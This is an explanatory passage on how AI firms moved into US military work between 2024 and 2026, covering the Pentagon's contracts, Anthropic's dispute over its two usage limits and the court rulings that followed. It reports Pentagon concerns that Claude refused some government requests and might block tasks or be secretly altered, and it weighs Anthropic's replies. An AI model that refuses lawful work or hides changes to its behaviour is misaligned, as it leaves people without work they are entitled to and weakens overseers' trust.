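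Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who had criticised claims that Maven was accurate, told The Intercept that a rule against "weapons" still allowed OpenAI to support the systems around a weapon. OpenAI took on such work within a year, agreeing with Anduril in December 2024 to develop AI that would help American forces detect, assess and respond to attacking drones. Altman said the partnership would protect military personnel and help the national security community use the technology responsibly. OpenAI maintained that the work complied with its policy because it was defensive and the systems were not designed to harm people.

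Defending troops against drones is one of the easier military uses to justify, as the Merops interceptor shows. But in January Felix had included destroying property among the uses that OpenAI disallowed, and air-defence systems are built to destroy drones. The Washington Post reported that some OpenAI employees objected on an internal forum. They asked how the company would prevent the technology's use against aircraft with people aboard, and one pointed out that Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, also began as an air-defence system. Managers replied that the agreement covered only defensive work.

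Altman's public reasoning also changed during the year. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to avoiding uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", without mentioning any country. In July 2024, Altman argued in The Washington Post that the United States and its allies had to lead in AI or authoritarian governments would. In April 2025, he told an interviewer that he did not expect OpenAI to help build weapons in the foreseeable future, but he would not rule it out for ever. He also doubted that most people wanted AI to make decisions about weapons.

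### Anthropic and Meta write exceptions

Anthropic's *Expanding Access to Claude for Government*, published in June 2024, described contractual exceptions to the company's general policy for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence, for instance to combat human trafficking, uncover covert influence campaigns or warn of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic still barred them from using it for disinformation, censorship, domestic surveillance, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

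Five months later, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud division to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024), Claude would look for patterns in large amounts of data, review documents and help officials prepare for urgent operations. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Anthropic's head of sales, Kate Earle Jensen, as saying this would greatly improve the agencies' analysis. An Anthropic employee who asked internally was told that the June restrictions still applied.

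Those restrictions were now harder to check, because people used Claude through Palantir rather than directly through Anthropic. Palantir also ran the Maven Smart System, which both analysts and the officers who choose targets use. An analyst who uses Claude to identify a building as a headquarters is analysing foreign intelligence, even if a colleague bombs the building the same day.

Amodei had fewer earlier positions to reverse than some of his rivals. He argued in his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that a coalition of democracies should use powerful AI to gain military superiority over autocracies, and share the technology's benefits with countries that joined them. He told the Financial Times that he saw no sense in refusing all defence and intelligence work, or in building anything a government might want. Neither view conflicts with the 2023 statement on extinction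 risk from AI, which he had signed.

Anthropic kept widening its exceptions. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, models for agencies that handle classified information. The Washington Times (2025) listed intelligence analysis, strategic planning and operational support among the expected uses. Anthropic advertised that these models refused less often when given classified material. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that by October the company was planning to let the Defense Department use them to conduct cyber operations, with a person involved. Until then Claude had only analysed cyber threats. The source attributed the change to models across the industry becoming more capable and reliable. That is a legitimate reason to revise a rule about reliability, but a company under pressure from its customer would probably give the same reason. The bans on weapons and domestic surveillance stayed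 in place.

Meta's position was different because anyone can download Llama and run it without Meta's knowledge. Llama's licence had prohibited military use since 2023, but Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an early version. Three days later Meta opened Llama to US defence and security agencies and to contractors that included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that American open models should become the world's standard instead of Chinese ones. The old ban had restrained only people who respected the licence, so lifting it for Americans reduced safety only a little, though it removed one reason for a cautious officer or contractor to hesitate to use Llama.

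### Hassabis and Google's reversal

Hassabis had made the most explicit promises. He had signed the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. When he and DeepMind's other leaders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that nobody would use its AI for military or surveillance purposes. That promise weakened over the next ten years, as TIME reported in 2024. DeepMind's leaders had hoped an ethics board would oversee its technology, but the board met once before Google replaced it with the company-wide AI Principles, which allowed military customers. DeepMind tried to gain more independence in 2021 and failed. In 2023 Google merged it with another AI team, and Google's cloud division was soon selling DeepMind's models to governments, including Israel's defence ministry.

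Nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter against these contracts in May 2024. They asked their leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off any military users, and create a body to keep such customers out. At a staff meeting in June, the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that customers had to obey Google's terms. But several Google employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of what government customers did on its cloud. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the signers' requests.

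On 4 February 2025, two weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration, Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance from its principles (Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025)). It promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" instead (SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025)). Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security.

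Hassabis defended the change in two interviews. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that democratic values were under threat and that capable models were now widely available, which had made much of the technology a commodity. He thought Google should help where it was "uniquely suited", above all in defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks. In April, Perrigo (2025) asked him in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* whether he had compromised on the 2014 promise in order to get the computing power he needed to build human-level AI. Hassabis didn't think so, and said that the world had become more dangerous but the principles had not changed, because the benefits of any project still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

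The documents contradict his last point. In 2018 Google put weapons on a list of things it would not pursue however large the benefit, but since 2025 it has weighed them like everything else. Google also did not need to drop the list to work on cyber defence. When Pichai published it, he said Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue (AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018)).

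His point about commodities is better. If an army can download a good enough model, Google's refusal to sell one prevents less than it would have in 2018. But Google would also have little power to set conditions on a sale, so his point is a stronger argument for selling than for the claim that selling makes military AI safer.

Hassabis told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which is consistent with the pledge he signed in 2018, and added that some countries were building them. Google no longer has a written rule that he could cite if its cloud division wanted to bid for such work. The staff who had wanted such a rule were still campaigning in May 2026, when DeepMind workers represented by the Communication Workers Union demanded an end to US and Israeli military use of Google's AI (Fortune, 2026).

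### The contracts of summer 2025

The Pentagon's central AI office (CDAO) announced three of the four contracts on 14 July 2025, a month after OpenAI's. CDAO (2025) said the contracts were for developing "agentic" AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for combat, intelligence and office work.

The $200 million figure is a ceiling. The Pentagon initially committed only $1,999,998 to Google, about 1 per cent of the maximum, according to the notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the same amount for Anthropic. All four deals are "other transaction agreements", which let the Pentagon order prototypes without following most of its usual purchasing rules. Poulson points out that such agreements also don't have to appear on the government's public spending website.

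Outsiders therefore knew little about the terms until 2026, when The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the companies agreed to do far more than sell access to a chatbot. They promised to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" and to refine their models for problems in areas "such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

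The Pentagon could brief the companies on missions, threats and its plans for AI, and give them test data based on military tasks. The companies' engineers and policy experts would in turn brief officials on what current and future models could do, run training seminars, and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google was also to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and report on how America's adversaries use AI. In a February 2026 amendment covering classified networks, OpenAI agreed to place engineers with military commands, including in theatres of war.

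Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later described as firm, since both had already agreed to work on "autonomous systems". The phrase is too vague to prove her point, because it could mean an armed drone that picks its own targets, an unarmed drone that inspects runways, or an agent that fills in purchase orders. The papers are better evidence of how closely the companies and the military worked together.

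They also support part of the case for engagement. Supporters had long claimed that taking part gets companies heard, and all four companies had a contractual right to comment on Pentagon strategy. But the stated aim of their comments was to ensure AI could be "delivered and scaled to meet the warfighter's needs". Unless the redacted pages contain something very different, the Pentagon was mostly asking for advice on how to adopt AI faster.

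### Testing and limits in the contract papers

The contracts gave the companies one task that clearly bore on safety, which was to forecast the risks of future models so that the Pentagon could avoid surprises and reduce the dangers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports the risks of its own product, and said that such forecasts favour speculative dangers over the errors models already make. Still, the people who train a model often learn of its faults first, and the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask them. The contracts would be a safeguard if someone independent checked their forecasts.

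DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reported that the Defense Department's AI office would not say how, or whether, it had tested the four models before making the awards. An official said the department would assess opportunities and risks as part of the prototyping. Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven and the Pentagon's first AI centre, thought officials owed the public a fuller answer. Khlaaf said proper testing usually takes much longer than the award process had, and noted that the department had recently cut its operational testing office by half. A few days before the announcement, xAI's Grok had praised Hitler in public posts after the company changed the chatbot's instructions.

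The official's answer would be reasonable if the department were still trying out prototypes to learn about them. But the CDAO said in the same July announcement that it was already providing generative models across the department through platforms including the Maven Smart System. Less than two years earlier, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had said that most commercial offerings "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles". Models had improved a great deal since then, but if the Pentagon had retested them and found that they now met the principles, it would have had good reason to announce the result.

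The released papers contain almost nothing about limits on use. The Intercept describes no clause in the 2025 agreements that forbids a particular use. However, the government blacked out many passages, including all descriptions of the products it added later, citing military secrecy and business confidentiality. The companies' usage policies may also have applied without being written out. One paper defines special OpenAI models for national security as having "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon say the paper was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the phrase (The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026)).

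### Executives in uniform

On 13 June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, who held the same post at Meta; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI and was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The Army called their unit Detachment 201, the Executive Innovation Corps. The four would serve about 120 hours a year and advise the Army on adopting commercial technology quickly.

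All of the new officers had ties to companies that sold to the military or hoped to. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million contract three days after Weil took his oath. Two weeks before Bosworth took his oath, Meta and Anduril announced that they would jointly build headsets for soldiers. The Pentagon had also just raised the maximum value of Palantir's Maven contract. There is no evidence that the commissions affected any of these deals, which must have been under negotiation for months.

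The Army said that the four would not work on projects involving their employers or share information that could benefit those companies. This addresses the most obvious conflict, an officer steering a contract to his own firm, but does less about general advice. If Weil persuaded the Army to use language models for planning, OpenAI would gain even if he never mentioned the company, because few others could supply them. Schmidt's position on the AI commission had raised the same problem, but he was a civilian adviser and the commission eventually had to publish its papers, whereas a reserve officer's advice normally stays inside the Army.

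Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. The company later won a contract of about $3.5 million from Cyber Command. Poulson asked what OpenAI had done to manage the apparent conflict of interest and got no answer. Nakasone may simply have been a good choice to oversee the security of models that foreign spies want to steal.

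### Politics, revenue and influence

World politics had changed since the companies wrote their rules. Russia had invaded Ukraine, where drones and software were deciding battles, and Chinese laboratories were catching up. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all gave this as a reason. The explanation fits Amodei best, because he had set out his view at length before the Palantir deal. It fits OpenAI's first step poorly, because the company justified that change by citing readability and a cybersecurity project, and Altman made his argument about authoritarian governments only six months later. It also fits Google poorly, because the company was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces before Hassabis said that world events required it. Google dropped its exclusions almost three years after the invasion of Ukraine and two weeks into Trump's second term.

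Companies rarely enter a market for its first contract, so if money drew AI companies to military work, the prospect of growth probably mattered more than the initial revenue. OpenAI was earning about $10 billion a year by June 2025. Even if it received the full $200 million over two years, the contract would add only about 1 per cent to its annual revenue. Fortune (2024) put the Pentagon's and the Department of Homeland Security's combined spending on AI projects over the previous two years at roughly $700 million. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found that federal spending on AI was rising steeply and remained focused on defence in 2026. Newcomers had also grown quickly. According to the Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI*, Palantir's and Anduril's share of defence revenue rose faster than that of most comparable contractors.

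Hassabis gave a commercial reason in his interview with Perrigo. He said that working with governments also lets Google work with other regulated industries, such as banking and health care. A bank may be more willing to trust a model with its accounts if the Pentagon already trusts it with secrets. The timing also fits a commercial motive. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced defence partnerships within five weeks at the end of 2024, as companies do when they fear that a rival will become the standard supplier. Trump's election on 5 November changed who would award the contracts, but nothing else in world politics changed that quickly.

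A company that sells to the military to influence it, and not only for revenue, should ask for limits, publish them, and keep them when the customer objects. Google instead gave up its exclusions before any known negotiation in which they could have been useful. OpenAI confined its Anduril work to air defence and said so publicly, but it had already dropped its broader rule. xAI launched a range of products called Grok for Government on the day of its award, and Musk, who like Hassabis had signed the 2018 pledge, announced no limits on how soldiers could use them.

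Anthropic has the best claim to have reduced the risk by taking part. It named the uses it would allow, kept its bans on weapons and domestic surveillance while it widened other permissions, and in 2026 refused a further contract rather than drop those bans. It also wanted the revenue and agreed with the government about China, so its motives are hard to separate. But signing would have served both of those motives, so the refusal is some evidence that it also cared about the bans.

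## Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's response, 2026

By January 2026, Anthropic placed fewer restrictions on its military customers than on its ordinary ones. Military customers could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop these two limits as well, the company refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. One federal court has since ruled that he broke the law, while another has upheld the designation under a different statute.

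Most of the facts are undisputed. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, set them out in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### The two limits

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because, as Dario Amodei told the Pentagon, Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. A later model might be reliable enough, so the limit could be temporary. The limit was stricter than Pentagon policy, which allows autonomous weapons after a senior review. But officers could still use Claude to help choose targets, as long as a person made the decision.

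The objection to mass surveillance was mainly about rights, and better models would strengthen it. Anthropic argued that AI had changed what surveillance of Americans could achieve in ways that existing law "was not written to address". An agency that buys phone location records once needed analysts to make sense of them, but a model could use them to profile millions of people individually. A promise to obey the law gives little protection against this if the law is out of date. Anthropic also had a technical worry that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

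Both limits were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software, and it couldn't see what military users asked Claude to do. If an officer had broken either limit, the company would probably have learned of it from a whistleblower or a newspaper. The limits were therefore a weaker safeguard than the phrase "red lines" suggests, and they gave Anthropic less of a veto than the Pentagon came to claim.

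### From negotiation to designation

In autumn 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions, but not these two.

Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January 2026. In a passage of his AI strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, his negotiator could not exempt Anthropic without departing from that order.

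Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He and Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March, and the emails became public on 30 June through one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Constantin noted in *Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei's position stayed the same throughout. On 15 January, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. Michael asked him to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

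The two sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply what the country needs. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the country needs a product that the first treats as too dangerous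 to use.

Amodei answered on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that using AI to defend democracies was of "existential importance", and that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But he said he could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

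More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment afterwards, on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

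### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that officials who answer to voters should decide which lawful uses to allow, rather than a supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made this argument after Lin's ruling. His group filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it can become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

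Officials also feared that a restricted model might fail in combat. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. In court the government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a later version. Such a change could be hard to detect, because nobody can fully predict a model's behaviour by inspecting it.

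Michael pointed to several incidents as reasons for distrust. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier during a military operation, had questioned Claude's use in that operation. Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

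The phone call is the most serious of these. An officer under attack may have only seconds to act, and if only a company's executives can waive a rule, they have a part in the decision even if they would readily say yes.

The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would hardly have restricted it at the time, and it was fighting mainly over who decides. A defence department can reasonably care about that, since it can't foresee every war. But without the limits, the public would have had only the department's own reading of the law in place of the earlier written promise.

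### Anthropic's replies

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict its technology case by case. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons resembled an engine maker's refusal to certify an engine above a certain altitude, which isn't a veto over the air force. The comparison doesn't work for surveillance, because Claude may be very good at it and Anthropic was substituting its own view of Americans' rights for the limits Congress had set.

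Anthropic had much stronger evidence on sabotage than the government did. Once a model is running on a military system, the company can't change it or switch it off, and the model doesn't change by itself. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. The government didn't dispute any of this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

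The incidents were also less alarming than Michael had suggested. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The executive had asked about the operation but taken no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy. The offer to grant exceptions by phone made the limits more flexible, but it weakened the company's position because a flat ban would have required no decisions from its executives.

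The Pentagon's worry about refusals is still partly justified. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of values, and such a model might decline a lawful order in a situation no tester thought of. But every supplier trains its models to refuse some requests, so this is a better argument for harder testing, or for models built for military work, than for excluding one company.

### Two statutes and two courts

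Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252, from the defence act for 2011 | Title 41, section 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chains |
| Possible source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
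| Measures under review | The designation, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | The exclusion from Pentagon purchasing |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, which the First Amendment forbids. In the roughly two years the two limits had been in force, the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and nobody had recorded a concern about the supply chain. Officials raised one only after the quarrel became public. Michael's memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether officials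 could lawfully cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

Lin ruled against the government on several other grounds. Hegseth had acted without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond. The law he used is aimed at covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon's files contained no discussion of a milder measure, although the law requires officials to consider one. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

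The company lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude and said it could choose another supplier.

A month later, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding such a risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The disagreement over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s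 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. That chance came after the exclusion took effect, and Anthropic told the court only on 4 June that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration.

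The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply chain risk, which in her view did not cover Anthropic. The judges had already divided at the hearing in May, when Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

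The two courts differed partly because the laws are worded differently. One law refers to "any person", which includes a company with honest motives, while the other refers to "an adversary", which probably does not. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary even though Congress's own statements suggest it had different threats in mind.

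But the judges also disagreed about the facts, above all about whether the government acted because of Anthropic's statements or its refusal to sign a contract term. Lin's view that it was the statements better explains the wider measures, since a contract dispute doesn't explain why Trump barred Claude from agencies with no military role. Katsas's view that it was the refusal better explains why the Pentagon dropped Claude from its own systems. Hegseth's January order ruled out the two limits, so the department would probably have dropped Claude even if Amodei had said nothing in public.

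That still doesn't explain why Hegseth needed a security designation when he could have ended the contract and accepted Amodei's help with the transition. The government answered that Claude also reached the Pentagon through other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules seem to deal with it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile the exclusion from Pentagon systems stands, and Lin's ruling blocks Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

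### Removing Claude

Civilian agencies acted within days of Trump's post. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, the Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Lin's injunction halted this wider ban in late March.

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude. In the order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes, the judges described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and thought the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war outweighed it.

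In September the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Palantir's Maven Smart System, and the BBC reported the same on 5 October. Claude may therefore have stayed in Maven for about six months after Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk, while the United States was at war with Iran. Anthropic had pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it. If officials had really expected sabotage, they would have had a strong reason to remove Claude even during the war, though the Pentagon could reply that no army removes working software in the middle of one.

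OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, but the military needed up to six months to remove Claude from its systems. A supplier whose product the military already uses evidently has more bargaining power than Google had over Maven in 2018, though Anthropic did not have enough to preserve its limits.

Other parts of the government were moving closer to Anthropic. In April the company began offering Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations for cyber defence. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, even though it is part of the Defense Department.

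### What the refusal achieved and what it cost

The refusal drew much attention to the two limits. Briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit came from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. Such briefs are a poor guide to public opinion because the people who file them choose to do so. The lawsuits also forced the release of documents. The Pentagon's AI office had said little about testing in 2025, but outsiders learned from Anthropic's sworn statements that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks.

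As precedent, Lin's ruling protects a supplier that criticises the Pentagon in public, but the D.C. Circuit's allows the Pentagon to treat a supplier's openly stated restrictions as a security risk. Because the D.C. Circuit hears every challenge under the 2018 act, its reading will govern later cases unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that backed Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty. A company that asks for a limit has to consider that the Pentagon may punish it for asking.

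Trump's June memorandum made such limits harder for every supplier to obtain. Trump might have issued it anyway, since Hegseth had already demanded "any lawful use" terms in January, but the fight with Anthropic gave officials an example of what they wanted to prevent.

Anthropic also lost influence inside the Pentagon when it gave up the access that came with its 2025 contract. Once Claude was gone, the two limits no longer applied to anything the department used. If Amodei had signed, his staff would have kept their access but lost the terms that set Anthropic apart. He would have been in much the same position as the officials Thomson described, who gave way on one issue to keep their influence for the next.

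It is harder to show that the limits made any military operation safer. Anthropic kept them when it was costly, but neither side described a case in which either limit stopped a military use of Claude. If the Pentagon really had no plans for either prohibited use, the limits prevented nothing while they were in force, though they might have mattered later under different officials or with a better model.

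Anthropic's business losses were smaller than they first appeared. The company lost its 2025 Pentagon contract. One partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers wrote to ask what the designation meant for them. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by at least half and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

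Most of that damage depended on Hegseth's order to contractors, which Lin blocked. Amodei (2026) had already told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The government cited reports of Anthropic's rising revenue in the spring as proof that the designation had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force by then. Anthropic still went public in November. A smaller company, or one that had lost its first hearing, might not have survived the same treatment, and its executives would know this when deciding whether to refuse.

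Congress could apply Anthropic's limits to every supplier, but the Senate committee's June draft of the defence bill would do so only in part. The draft would require a way for a person to intervene, which is weaker than Anthropic's limit on weapons because a weapon that a person can interrupt may still select its own targets. The draft's rules on autonomous weapons do not cover surveillance of Americans, an area where Anthropic had complained that the law was out of date.

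## What rival companies agreed to, and how the models were used in war, 2026

Anthropic's main competitors accepted the terms it had refused. By 23 February xAI had signed a deal to let the military use Grok on classified networks for all lawful purposes, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI signed four days later, and Altman announced the deal hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand (Fortune, 2026). Google followed in late April.

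Until then Claude had been the only model on those networks, and officials expected trouble replacing it. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), one official conceded that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. But by early May the Pentagon had agreements for classified networks with seven companies, which DW lists as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia, Musk's SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. Tom's Hardware reports that Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said he wanted to avoid depending on a single supplier. With seven suppliers, the Pentagon has less reason than it had in February to accept limits from any of them.

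### What each company accepted

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful uses |
| Stated limits | No mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | AI "should not" serve domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | None known |
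| Who interprets them | The Pentagon in daily use; OpenAI says it could end the contract over a breach | The Pentagon; Google has no veto | The Pentagon |
| Technical safeguards | Cloud servers only; OpenAI runs its own filters | Google adjusts its safety settings at the government's request | None known |
| Staff | Cleared engineers and safety researchers | None known | None known |

The evidence behind the three columns is uneven. OpenAI published part of its contract. Google's is classified, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from a report in The Information. The OpenAI papers that The Intercept obtained include a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but they don't include those companies' classified deals, which may contain one.

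Google's stated limit on weapons adds nothing to Pentagon policy, which already requires "appropriate" human judgment. On one reading, Google's wording would permit mass surveillance of Americans if a person oversaw it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the contract as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

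More than 560 Google employees had asked Sundar Pichai in a letter to refuse such a deal. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that they published the letter on a Monday and that news of the agreement broke within hours. The letter had no visible effect on the terms.

### OpenAI's defence of its terms

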